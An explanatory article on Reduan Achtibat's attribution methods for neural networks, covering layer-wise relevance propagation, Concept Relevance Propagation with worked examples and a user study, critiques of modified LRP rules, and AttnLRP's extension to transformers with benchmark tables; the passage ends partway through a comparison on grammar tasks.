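# Reduan Achtibat's concept-level attribution methods for explaining neural networks

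## Who Reduan Achtibat is and how relevance propagation works

Reduan Achtibat is a machine-learning researcher in Berlin. The Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) lists him in its explainable AI group, which Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin head. He works on attribution, which scores how much each input or internal unit of a neural network contributed to a particular output. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which breaks an image model's prediction down by the internal features behind it. Achtibat and Maximilian Dreyer contributed equally to the paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), on which Achtibat is the only first author, adapted the method underlying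 CRP to transformers, the architecture of today's language models. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, examines how language models retrieve information from their prompts. Achtibat shares first authorship of that paper with Patrick Kahardipraja. Samek, Lapuschkin and Thomas Wiegand are co-authors of all three papers. Achtibat also hosts the code for CRP (zennit-crp, available through PyPI) and AttnLRP (LRP-eXplains-Transformers, or LXT). LXT's developers note that the technique at its core is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

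### Explaining one prediction and describing a whole model

The core technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), distributes a model's output score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder, Samek and colleagues introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). For an image classifier, the result is a heatmap in which each pixel's colour shows its share of the score.

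Fraunhofer HHI's 2025 retrospective, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, divides the field into three phases. From 2012 to 2018, researchers explained individual predictions, using methods such as LRP. From 2018 to 2023, they studied what the units inside a model had learned, and the retrospective places CRP in this phase. Since 2023, they have aimed to inventory whole models systematically. Samek compares this task to documenting every part of an Airbus and presents SemanticLens, another of the group's systems, as a start on it. In *Artificial intelligence: explain or not explain?*, he describes the same sequence as three "waves" and expects the methods to move from explanation to intervention, such as steering language models away from hallucinations.

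This history was written by participants, and it illustrates each phase with a method from Berlin. Researchers were already scoring pixels in 2014, by taking gradients or covering parts of the image, so the institute's description of LRP as the first method to explain neural networks systematically needs some qualification. *AttnLRP* cites both lines of work. Bach and colleagues added a particular way of dividing up the network's output score.

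In the best-known result of the first phase, heatmaps showed that a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses was relying on a copyright watermark. BIFOLD, a Berlin machine-learning institute that employs several of these researchers, adds in its version of the same article that about one-fifth of the horse pictures carried the watermark. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

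A heatmap was enough in that case because the watermark and the horse occupy different pixels. It helps much less when several possible features are in the same place. In the CRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. The model put three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heatmaps highlighted the area around the eyes. The heatmaps don't show which features the model used there.

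Another approach is to catalogue the model's units, usually with activation maximization, which describes a unit by the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the top dozen images for a unit all contain fur, the unit presumably responds to fur. The catalogue describes what the model as a whole can respond to, but not which units played a part in classifying a particular photograph.

CRP combines the two by scoring the internal units for one prediction, then showing example images for the highest-scoring units. For the faces, Achtibat and colleagues traced the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows, and the oldest mainly to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. People named these features by looking at the example images. LRP computes the scores, and understanding what a score means requires following the arithmetic.

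### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, while the activations vary with the input.

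Image networks mostly use filters, small sets of weights that slide across the picture. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. A filter that responds to fur does so wherever fur appears, so the channel is a natural unit to score. In the CRP paper, a "concept" is in practice a pattern that a channel responds to and a person can name.

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes a matching score with every token it can draw on, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up information from the tokens in those proportions. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, followed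 by a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. The units of this network are called feed-forward neurons. Achtibat and his AttnLRP co-authors cite earlier findings that language models store factual knowledge in these neurons, which is one reason they wanted relevance scores for them as well as for the input.

### How LRP divides up a score

LRP assigns attribution scores, called relevance, after the network has produced its output. The user picks the output to explain, such as the score for "dog", and sets its relevance equal to its value.

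Take a unit j that already has relevance Rⱼ. Each unit i in the layer below contributed its activation times the connecting weight, and the contributions add up to zⱼ:

zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ  and  zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ

Unit j now passes its relevance down in proportion to those contributions. The amount that goes from j to i is the message

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A unit in the lower layer usually feeds several units above it and so receives several messages. Its relevance is their sum:

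Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j)

The procedure then repeats one layer further down. Relevance passes back through a ReLU unchanged, since that function has only one input. Bach and colleagues interpret positive relevance at the input layer as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

The fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to one, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the output. This property, called conservation, lets us read a unit's relevance as a share of the output. If the output is 6 and a unit has relevance 3, the unit accounts for half of the output.

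A network small enough to check by hand has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ = 4  
h₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 1  
y = h₁ + 2h₂ = 6

The output starts with relevance 6. h₁ contributed 4 to the output and h₂ contributed 2 × 1 = 2, so they receive relevance 4 and 2. h₁ got 2 from each input, so it passes relevance 2 back to each. h₂ got +2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1, so when its relevance of 2 is divided in proportion, x₁ receives +4 and x₂ receives −2.

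| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 |

So x₁ ends up with all 6 and x₂ with nothing. If these were pixels, x₂ would be blank on the heatmap, like a pixel the network never used. But x₂ raised the output through h₁ and lowered it by the same amount through h₂. The middle columns show both effects, which cancel in the last column. This is why CRP lets relevance flow only through chosen units, which keeps the columns separate.

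The score of zero for x₂ is right in the sense that changing x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 6. But with ReLUs on the hidden units, changing x₂ to 3 drops h₂ to zero and raises h₁ to 8, so the output becomes 8. The score therefore describes what x₂ does only at this input and others near it.

Conservation alone does not determine these numbers, since giving each input 3 would also conserve the total. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and they gave an example of a bad rule, in which a unit shares out relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution. This conserves the total, but every input gets the same sign as the output. Applied to h₂ above, the rule would give x₂ a positive share for a contribution that made h₂ smaller. The argument for the proportional rule is that it follows what the network computed in the forward pass.

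### The stabiliser, the gamma rule and what they cost

A shorter way to the same answer is to substitute the hidden units into the output, which gives y = 3x₁ + 0x₂. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with each input, is therefore 3 and 0, and multiplying it by the inputs gives 6 and 0 again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, lists among the known equivalences that the basic form of LRP reduces to input times gradient on ReLU networks without biases. This is a fair objection to the basic rule, because a gradient is easier to compute and explain. The rule also inherits the gradient's main weakness, which is that it tends to be noisy in deep networks. The case for LRP is largely that it allows other rules.

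The smallest change is the stabiliser. If both inputs were 1, h₂ would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the rule would divide by zero. LRP implementations therefore add a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

This version is known as the ε-rule. With ε = 0.01 and h₂ = 1, about one per cent of the relevance at h₂ is not passed on. Biases also take a share of the relevance, since they contribute to the sums. Achtibat and colleagues follow the 2015 paper in treating a bias as one more neuron, so its share counts as preserved, but the scores at the input no longer have to add up to the output.

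The gamma rule goes further and changes the proportions. It increases the positive weights, replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺ in the formula that Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* reproduces, where w⁺ is w if it is positive and zero otherwise. The software sets γ to 0.25 by default. In the example, this raises the positive contribution to h₂ from 2 to 2.5 and leaves the negative one at −1, so h₂ sends down 3.33 and −1.33. Nothing changes at h₁ or at the output, where all the weights are positive. The inputs finish with 5.33 and 0.67. The total is still 6, but the scores no longer match input times gradient. With very large γ, they would approach 4 and 2.

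The gamma rule is meant to reduce noise. In many units of a deep network, large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The ε-rule then sends down large messages of opposite sign, which make the map speckled. Boosting the positive contributions reduces this noise but can also produce misleading scores. In the example, x₂ now has a positive score, although removing it would not change the output. Achtibat and colleagues apply the gamma rule only where they think the noise reduction outweighs this drawback. They saw strong noise in vision transformers and negligible noise in language models, so in the AttnLRP paper they use the gamma rule for the linear layers of the vision models and the ε-rule for those of the language models.

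Researchers normally choose rules layer by layer, and Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) wrote a guide to doing so in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A relevance score therefore depends on decisions by the person who computes it. Sarpong and Commey argue that this is true of every attribution method, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Conservation doesn't determine which rule is better, so researchers have to test for faithfulness, which is how well the scores match what the model relies on.

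For transformers, the difficulty comes earlier, because the proportional rule requires a sum of activations multiplied by fixed weights. The weights an attention head uses to mix tokens are themselves activations, computed for each input by a softmax, which is not a sum of separate contributions. Propagating relevance back through the head therefore requires deciding how much to assign to the information it moved and how much to the scores that selected that information.

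## Concept Relevance Propagation: which concepts an image model used, and where

CRP adds a mask to LRP. The user picks an output to explain and one or more channels in some layer. Relevance flows back from the output to that layer as usual. The software then sets the relevance of every other channel in the layer to zero and propagates the rest backwards. The resulting heatmap covers only the part of the output score that passed through the chosen channels, such as the part of a "dog" score that came through a channel for fur.

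In the earlier worked example, keeping only h₁ gives the inputs relevances of (2, 2), and keeping only h₂ gives them (4, −2). These are the two middle columns of the table. Each map sums to the relevance of the unit it came through, so the sum of a conditional heatmap measures how much its channel contributed.

LRP already applied a mask of this kind at the output layer, where it starts from one output and ignores the rest. Achtibat and colleagues extended the masking to every layer. Channels chosen in the same layer combine like a logical "or", because relevance may pass through any of them, while conditions in different layers combine like an "and". Users can also add up the scores over part of a picture to see which channels mattered there.

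These totals can contradict the impression a heatmap gives. In one picture of a dog, the ordinary heatmap was strongest around the eye, but the "fur" channel contributed more to the "dog" score than the "eye" channel did. The eye stood out because its relevance was concentrated in a few pixels, while the fur's was spread over the body. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. CRP showed that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture found mostly on the torso, and that a channel for red spots had detected a red stripe in the tail as well as the one on the head.

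### Example images and concept graphs

A conditional heatmap shows where a channel mattered, but users need example images to see what the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues propose choosing these images by relevance maximization (RelMax), which ranks them by how relevant the channel was to the output. Activation maximization instead ranks them by how strongly the channel was activated. Their software crops each image to the region that can influence the channel and blacks out pixels with little relevance. They ranked 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, for all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. This took less than half an hour on one graphics card. After that, finding and mapping the most relevant channels for a new picture takes under a second.

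The two rankings differ because a strongly active channel may have no effect on the answer. For example, if a unit in the next layer adds the channel's signal to a larger negative one, the sum is below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero and no relevance passes back through that unit. In one channel of another network, a ResNet, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and their average relevance was only 0.11.

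Of the ten classes that most activated one VGG-16 channel, eight were road vehicles and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance were alligator, limousine and crocodile. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for the top alligator picture, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance, but 27th, with 0.8%, for the ambulance picture that activated it most. The model apparently used this detector of coarse patterns to recognize reptile skin, whereas activation maximization would have suggested fruit and vegetables.

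RelMax relies on the relevance scores being correct. If LRP assigns relevance wrongly, RelMax will pick images that fit the error, and those images may still look coherent. It also favours images that the model classified with high confidence, because relevance starts from the size of the output. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets of examples, which seems right.

The same arithmetic links channels to one another. A channel passes its relevance to the channels in the layer below, and summing what each lower channel receives over all positions gives its share. The strongest links form a graph of concepts for one prediction. For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the graph linked a channel that the researchers named "animal on branch" to lower channels for horizontal wood, brown knobbly surfaces and colourful feathers. The graph applies to a single picture, whereas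 earlier graphs of this type described how features interact across a whole class, but it shows only the top two contributors at each step.

### Watermarks and keyboards

The most useful demonstration involves a Clever Hans feature, an accidental cue in the data. A VGG-16 network classified a picture as "safe", and the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues identified the most relevant channels in that band. Activation maximization suggested that they detect white strokes, but the RelMax examples were mostly pictures with writing on them.

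The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant of these filters one after another and recorded the model's confidence in its four leading classes. The watermark helped the model recognise the safe, but the model could do so without it. This is better evidence than a heatmap because it comes from changing the network and measuring the effect. The experiment covers one picture, and the paper's supplement describes another case in which the model depended strongly on such a cue.

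They also searched in reverse, looking for the classes to which one of these filters, number 361, was most relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks, some so faint that a person checking the dataset could easily miss them. But the model also used filter 361 for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs. Deleting the filter would therefore probably harm other classes, so the researchers recommend correcting the model only for the contaminated classes.

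Relevance can also distinguish channels that look redundant. Four filters in the network's last convolutional layer all responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps were similar on the same pictures, but their relevance differed. For a picture of a remote control, two filters for round buttons received positive relevance and a filter for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost exactly reversed. The fourth filter had little relevance in either case but mattered for typewriter keyboards. Merging the four filters because they activate together would remove a distinction that the model uses.

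### The user study

In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps non-experts. They trained two VGG-16 models, one of them on pictures that all had a black border, so the border carried no information. For the other, the border appeared only on pictures from 30 classes, and the model learned to use it as a cue. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. A separate group of 25 people used each of the five explanation methods.

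| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer, came second to CRP. Ordinary LRP and SHAP, a method based on removing features, came next. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path to the input, came last. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The Integrated Gradients group reported the highest confidence, about 77%, just above the CRP group's 76%. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods.

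The advantage is large, but the task was narrow. Participants knew which artifact to look for, and real users of a heatmap usually don't. Even with that help, the CRP group saw an influence in more than a quarter of the cases where there was none. CRP also gave people more to look at, with example images as well as heatmaps, so the study doesn't show which part helped. According to the paper, the researchers chose 25 people per group so that CRP's lead would be statistically significant. That could be ordinary planning, but the result would be weaker if they chose the number after seeing data.

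### What a channel's name leaves out

Achtibat and colleagues promise "deep insights into the model's representation and reasoning" in their abstract. Much of that insight depends on labels such as "fur" and "red spot", which people choose. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are subjective and describe a mistake of their own. In one set of pictures, they focused on a striking red dot on a bird's head, but the channel was responding to the stripes on its breast. They also publish explanations that they found hard to interpret. For a koala, several of the top channels pointed to the face, and the researchers could not tell whether these channels detected fur, the eyes or both.

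CRP also treats each channel as a single concept, for convenience. But the channel for cars and coarse patterns is polysemantic, meaning it carries more than one concept. Sometimes several channels also share a concept. CRP can mask these channels as a group, but someone has to identify the group first.

The named concepts may also cover little of the prediction. In the paper's example of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel, for cat-like heads and fur, had 5.8% of the total relevance, so the top five channels had at most 29%. An explanation that named only those five concepts would leave out many others and make the prediction look simpler than it was.

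*PURE* (2024), a later paper from the Berlin group, addresses mixed channels directly. Its premise is that a polysemantic neuron receives its different features by different routes. For each of the images that activate the neuron most, the method computes how much the neurons in a lower layer contributed. It then clusters the images by these contributions and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. In the paper's example, a neuron that responded to both dogs and mazes splits into "hairy dog" and "maze". The split works only to the extent that the routes are separate. Other research groups have often used sparse autoencoders for this problem, additional networks that learn to represent a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

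*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) addresses the naming of neurons. SemanticLens gives a neuron's example images to a second model, trained on several kinds of data such as pictures and text, which turns them into a vector. Users can then search a network's neurons by meaning or compare two networks without inspecting each neuron by eye. This scales far better than human labelling, but the labels depend on what the second model recognises. A neuron that responds to several concepts still gets a single vector unless a method like PURE has split it first.

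### Do the heatmaps depend on the later layers?

A more basic objection is that the relevance scores depend on which LRP rule is used. The worked example used the basic rule. The CRP paper uses the closely related ε-rule for the fully connected layers near the output, but the z⁺-rule for most convolutional layers. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions and is the limit of the gamma rule as γ grows. In the worked example, it would change the map through h₂ from (4, −2) to (2, 0), which would again hide the opposition that the mask revealed.

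Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that such rules lose information about the later layers, which decide the class. Under the z⁺-rule, every unit passes down shares that are zero or positive, and repeating this over many layers evens out differences in where the relevance started. For example, suppose each layer has two units, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to B, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. If all the relevance starts at A, the A three layers down holds 58.3% of it. If it all starts at B, that same unit holds 55.6%. After a few more layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. Negative shares can prevent this because they can enlarge differences as well as shrink them.

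Sixt and colleagues proved that products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under fairly general conditions. To measure the effect in real networks, they sent two random sets of relevance scores backwards and compared the directions of the results. For almost all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. LRP's basic rule did not converge. On a picture with a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule gave nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

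They also tested a mixture of rules close to the one in CRP, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and z⁺ in the convolutional ones. This partly helped on VGG-16, where the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could not change the detail within a region. On a ResNet the problem remained.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Lapuschkin and Samek, replied to critics of LRP. They examined a test that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018, which replaces a network's later weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. They showed that the usual similarity measure favours noisy heatmaps, so a meaningless random map gets an excellent score. They also showed that randomising the later layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. Strongly active regions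 tend to stay influential, and in a ResNet some signals bypass the randomised layer, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same.

Their other evidence was a perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They blurred the regions that each method scored highest and recorded how far the model's output fell. Several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

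The reply is convincing about the randomisation test, at least as a way of ranking methods, and Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should change when the weights do. But it does not answer the convergence argument, because the cat-and-dog comparison involves no randomisation. ImageNet pictures mostly show one object, so a method could do well in the perturbation test by finding that object, whichever class the user asked about. LRP can therefore be good at locating important regions and still be poor at separating the evidence for two classes. The matter was still open years later. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps show which input information the model used and should not be read as scores for the inputs, and Sarpong and Commey still list failed sanity checks as a known risk of modified rules.

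The objection applies to some CRP results more than others. Sixt and colleagues did not test CRP, but their argument suggests that heatmaps for different channels could highlight different regions but still be too similar in fine detail. The relevance scores of channels near the output are less affected. In the laptop case, the four filters are in the last convolutional layer, so their opposite signs arose in the fully connected layers, before the z⁺-rule had any effect. The watermark result rests partly on switching filters off, which requires no propagation rule.

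### An application to brain scans

In *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), including Achtibat, Dreyer, Lapuschkin and Samek, applied CRP and RelMax to a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. The network used maps of R2*, a magnetic resonance measurement that rises with the iron content of grey matter. It distinguished scans of 117 patients from those of 219 healthy people with a balanced accuracy of about 76%. Its most relevant channels concentrated in and next to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures where earlier studies had found increased iron in patients. A conventional comparison of the same scans also found higher R2* there.

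The agreement with anatomy is encouraging, but this set-up is the most exposed to the convergence problem because it uses the z⁺-rule in every layer. The average concept maps for patients and controls looked so alike that the researchers displayed the differences between them. Those differences may partly reflect differences between the input brains, regardless of what the final layers did. But Sixt and colleagues themselves name Alzheimer's scans as a case where ignoring later layers may do little damage, since local features predict the disease and a scan contains no competing object. Training also steered the result somewhat by rewarding the network for placing relevance inside the brain, though not specifically in the basal ganglia.

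A follow-up on the same patients, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such choices matter. It compared a model given scans with the skull removed, which was 77.0% accurate, with a model given whole scans and the training reward, which was 75.9% accurate. The rewarded model's heatmaps centred on the basal ganglia, while the other model's heatmaps suggested that it relied more on the outline and volume of the brain. Only the rewarded model's heatmaps fell into groups that matched patients and controls, and only after the researchers aligned all the brains to a standard template. Both studies compare heatmaps with anatomy. A direct test would be to alter the R2* values in the basal ganglia and check whether the diagnosis changes.

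## AttnLRP: extending relevance propagation to transformers

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It multiplies queries by keys to get matching scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and multiplies the weights by the values. The LRP rules for image networks fit neither the softmax nor these multiplications, in which both factors are activations.

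### Why ordinary LRP fails on attention

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 is multiplied by a value of 12, and the product, 6, has relevance 6. The ε-rule requires one of the two factors to be constant. The value receives all 6 if we hold the attention weight constant, and the attention weight receives all 6 if we hold the value constant. Applying the rule to both therefore assigns a total relevance of 12, twice that of the product. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the same doubling happens for whole matrix products.

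The softmax causes a worse problem. Two matching scores of zero produce weights of 0.5 each, so a score of zero can have a non-zero output that carries relevance. Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers passed this relevance straight back to the score. Suppose the score is zero because its two parts, +2 and −2, cancel, and it receives relevance 0.5. The next step divides by the score plus a small stabiliser, ε. If ε is one millionth, the two parts receive plus and minus one million. In an example on Meta's LLaMa 2 model, methods like these produced relevances with magnitudes of up to 10¹⁵, while stable methods stayed between −4 and 4.

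CP-LRP, which Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids both problems by treating the attention weights as constants. The head then becomes a weighted sum of values, so the ε-rule applies and no relevance reaches the softmax. But queries and keys also get no relevance, so CP-LRP can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. For example, a word in a question may matter mainly because it directs a head to the right sentence, and CP-LRP misses that part of its influence.

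*Playing the network backward* (2026) also holds attention constant and describes this as an assumption about the question being asked, which is what values relevance flowed through, given the attention the model used. That question is reasonable but narrower than asking what produced the output.

### The AttnLRP rules

Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Each input contributes its value times the function's slope with respect to that input, and a bias term accounts for the remainder.

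**Multiplication.** The factors receive equal shares, so the weight and the value in the example get 3 each. The argument is that the product would be zero if either factor were zero, which gives both the same claim to the result. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, lead to the same split when zero is the baseline. For attention, the relevance of each number in the head's output first goes to the tokens in proportion to weight times value. Half of each token's share then goes to its weight and half to its value. If Aⱼᵢ is the weight that token j gives to token i, Vᵢₚ is the p-th number in token i's value and Oⱼₚ is the p-th number in the output for token j, the weight receives

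R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ · Vᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2 · Oⱼₚ)

The factor of 2 removes the doubling.

Transformers repeatedly normalise each token's list of numbers, rescaling it to a standard size. Doubling all the inputs leaves the result unchanged, so in a straight-line approximation at the actual input, the inputs' contributions nearly cancel and almost all the relevance goes to the bias. AttnLRP instead uses the identity rule, which assigns each rescaled number's relevance to the original number. CP-LRP already used this rule, and Achtibat and colleagues add a derivation with zero as the reference point.

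**Softmax.** Write xᵢ for the matching scores, sᵢ for the weights that come out and R′ᵢ for the relevance arriving at those weights. The scores receive

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

The bracket compares the relevance a weight received with its proportional share of the total. If every token's relevance is proportional to its weight, all the brackets are zero, because shifting attention slightly between those tokens would make no difference.

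For scores of 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose all the relevance arrives at the first weight, so R′ is (1, 0). The first score receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27. The second receives zero because its score is zero, which prevents the explosion. The bias absorbs the remaining 0.73, so relevance is conserved only if the bias's share is counted. Achtibat and colleagues defend counting it by arguing that a softmax has something like a built-in bias, since it gives equal weights even when every score is zero.

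That justifies some loss, but not exactly this much. With both scores at zero, the first weight would have been 0.5, so the scores account for 0.23 of its 0.73, or 32%. The rule assigns them 27%. The difference is approximation error, which grows as attention concentrates on one token. For scores of 10 and 0, the first weight is nearly 1, where the curve is almost flat, so the first score receives less than 0.001 even though it is why the head attends to that token. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation and point out that half the relevance still passes through the value, but the half meant to explain why the head attends to a token is mostly lost when attention is most concentrated.

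### The 2024 tests

Achtibat and colleagues presented AttnLRP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and tested it on models that are now several generations old. Their main evidence is a perturbation test. For a language model, they replaced tokens with zeros one after another, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the output score at each step. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The test result is the area between the two curves, which is the average gap in the output score and is about zero for random rankings.

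| Method | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | ViT-B-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with gamma rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 |

In the Wikipedia column, the task is to predict the next word of an article. AttnLRP's closest competitor there, gradient-weighted attention rollout, weights each layer's attention by its gradients, then multiplies the results across layers. It can't score feed-forward neurons, which AttnLRP does while propagating relevance back to the input.

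The last column provides little evidence about the new attention rules. On ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, AttnLRP scores 2.79 with the ε-rule throughout. The gamma rule raises this to 6.19 and improves CP-LRP nearly as much. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. They chose the gamma settings by searching with the same kind of perturbation test, and those settings may not carry over to other models.

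Zeroing out tokens creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the output may be partly due to the unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a faithfulness test as valid only if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Ordinary language models don't meet this condition. Comparing two orders of removing tokens reduces the problem because both runs use the same replacement, but it doesn't eliminate it.

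The test also checks only the order of the scores, so it can't confirm that a token with half the relevance accounts for half the output, a reading that conservation encourages. "Soft" versions of the test use the scores as the probability of keeping each token, but *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can do better on them just by giving higher scores on average, because more of the text is kept.

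### Question answering with Mixtral

A second test used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. For questions the model had answered correctly, Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the token each method ranked most relevant was part of the answer in the passage. On Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top token was in the answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

Mixtral has two further operations that multiply activations together. Its feed-forward layers multiply one set of activations by another, which acts as a gate, and a router uses a softmax to weight several alternative feed-forward networks, the "experts". Starting from CP-LRP, the researchers added their rules one part at a time:

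| Rules in use | Top token in the answer |
|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP rules for attention | 0.70 |
| … and for the gated layers | 0.78 |
| … and for the router | 0.96 |

So attention accounts for less than half of the improvement. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gates or routers, and Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by treating the gates and routing weights as constants. The large gap on Mixtral therefore comes partly from parts of the network that CP-LRP wasn't designed for. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither gates nor routers, the gap was only 0.03 (0.94 against 0.91).

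AttnLRP did not score highest on every measure. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output, produced positive scores that overlapped more with the answer on Mixtral (0.83, against 0.72 for AttnLRP).

This test also assumes that a good explanation points to the answer. When the model was asked which country Normandy is in, AttnLRP highlighted "France" most strongly and CP-LRP highlighted "Normandy". The model could hardly have found "France" without using "Normandy", even though "France" looks like the better explanation. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not entirely accurate and treat the results as showing a trend.

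### Time and memory

AttnLRP's clearest advantage over methods like AtMan is speed. If the software recomputes activations to save memory, AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for a text of any length, whereas removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for every token.

AttnLRP's drawback is its memory use, which grows with the square root of the number of layers even with recomputation. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, AttnLRP ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 before reaching the full context of 4,096 tokens, which the perturbation method could handle.

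Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) made AttnLRP faster in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They showed that altering a few operations makes the ordinary gradient, multiplied by the activations, equal the relevance. For a product, the software treats half of the result as a constant, which leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each factor gets an equal share of the relevance. This implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original code. They also proved that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as input times gradient for that operation.

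### Does sending relevance through the softmax help?

Arras and colleagues, who include AttnLRP's co-authors Lapuschkin and Samek, also compared the methods on grammar. They collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and used the methods to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two forms. The verb's subject determines the correct form, so it should be among the most relevant tokens. The table shows how often the subject was one of the two most relevant tokens.

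| Model | AttnLRP | LRP with constant attention | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.688 | – |
| GPT2-small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 |

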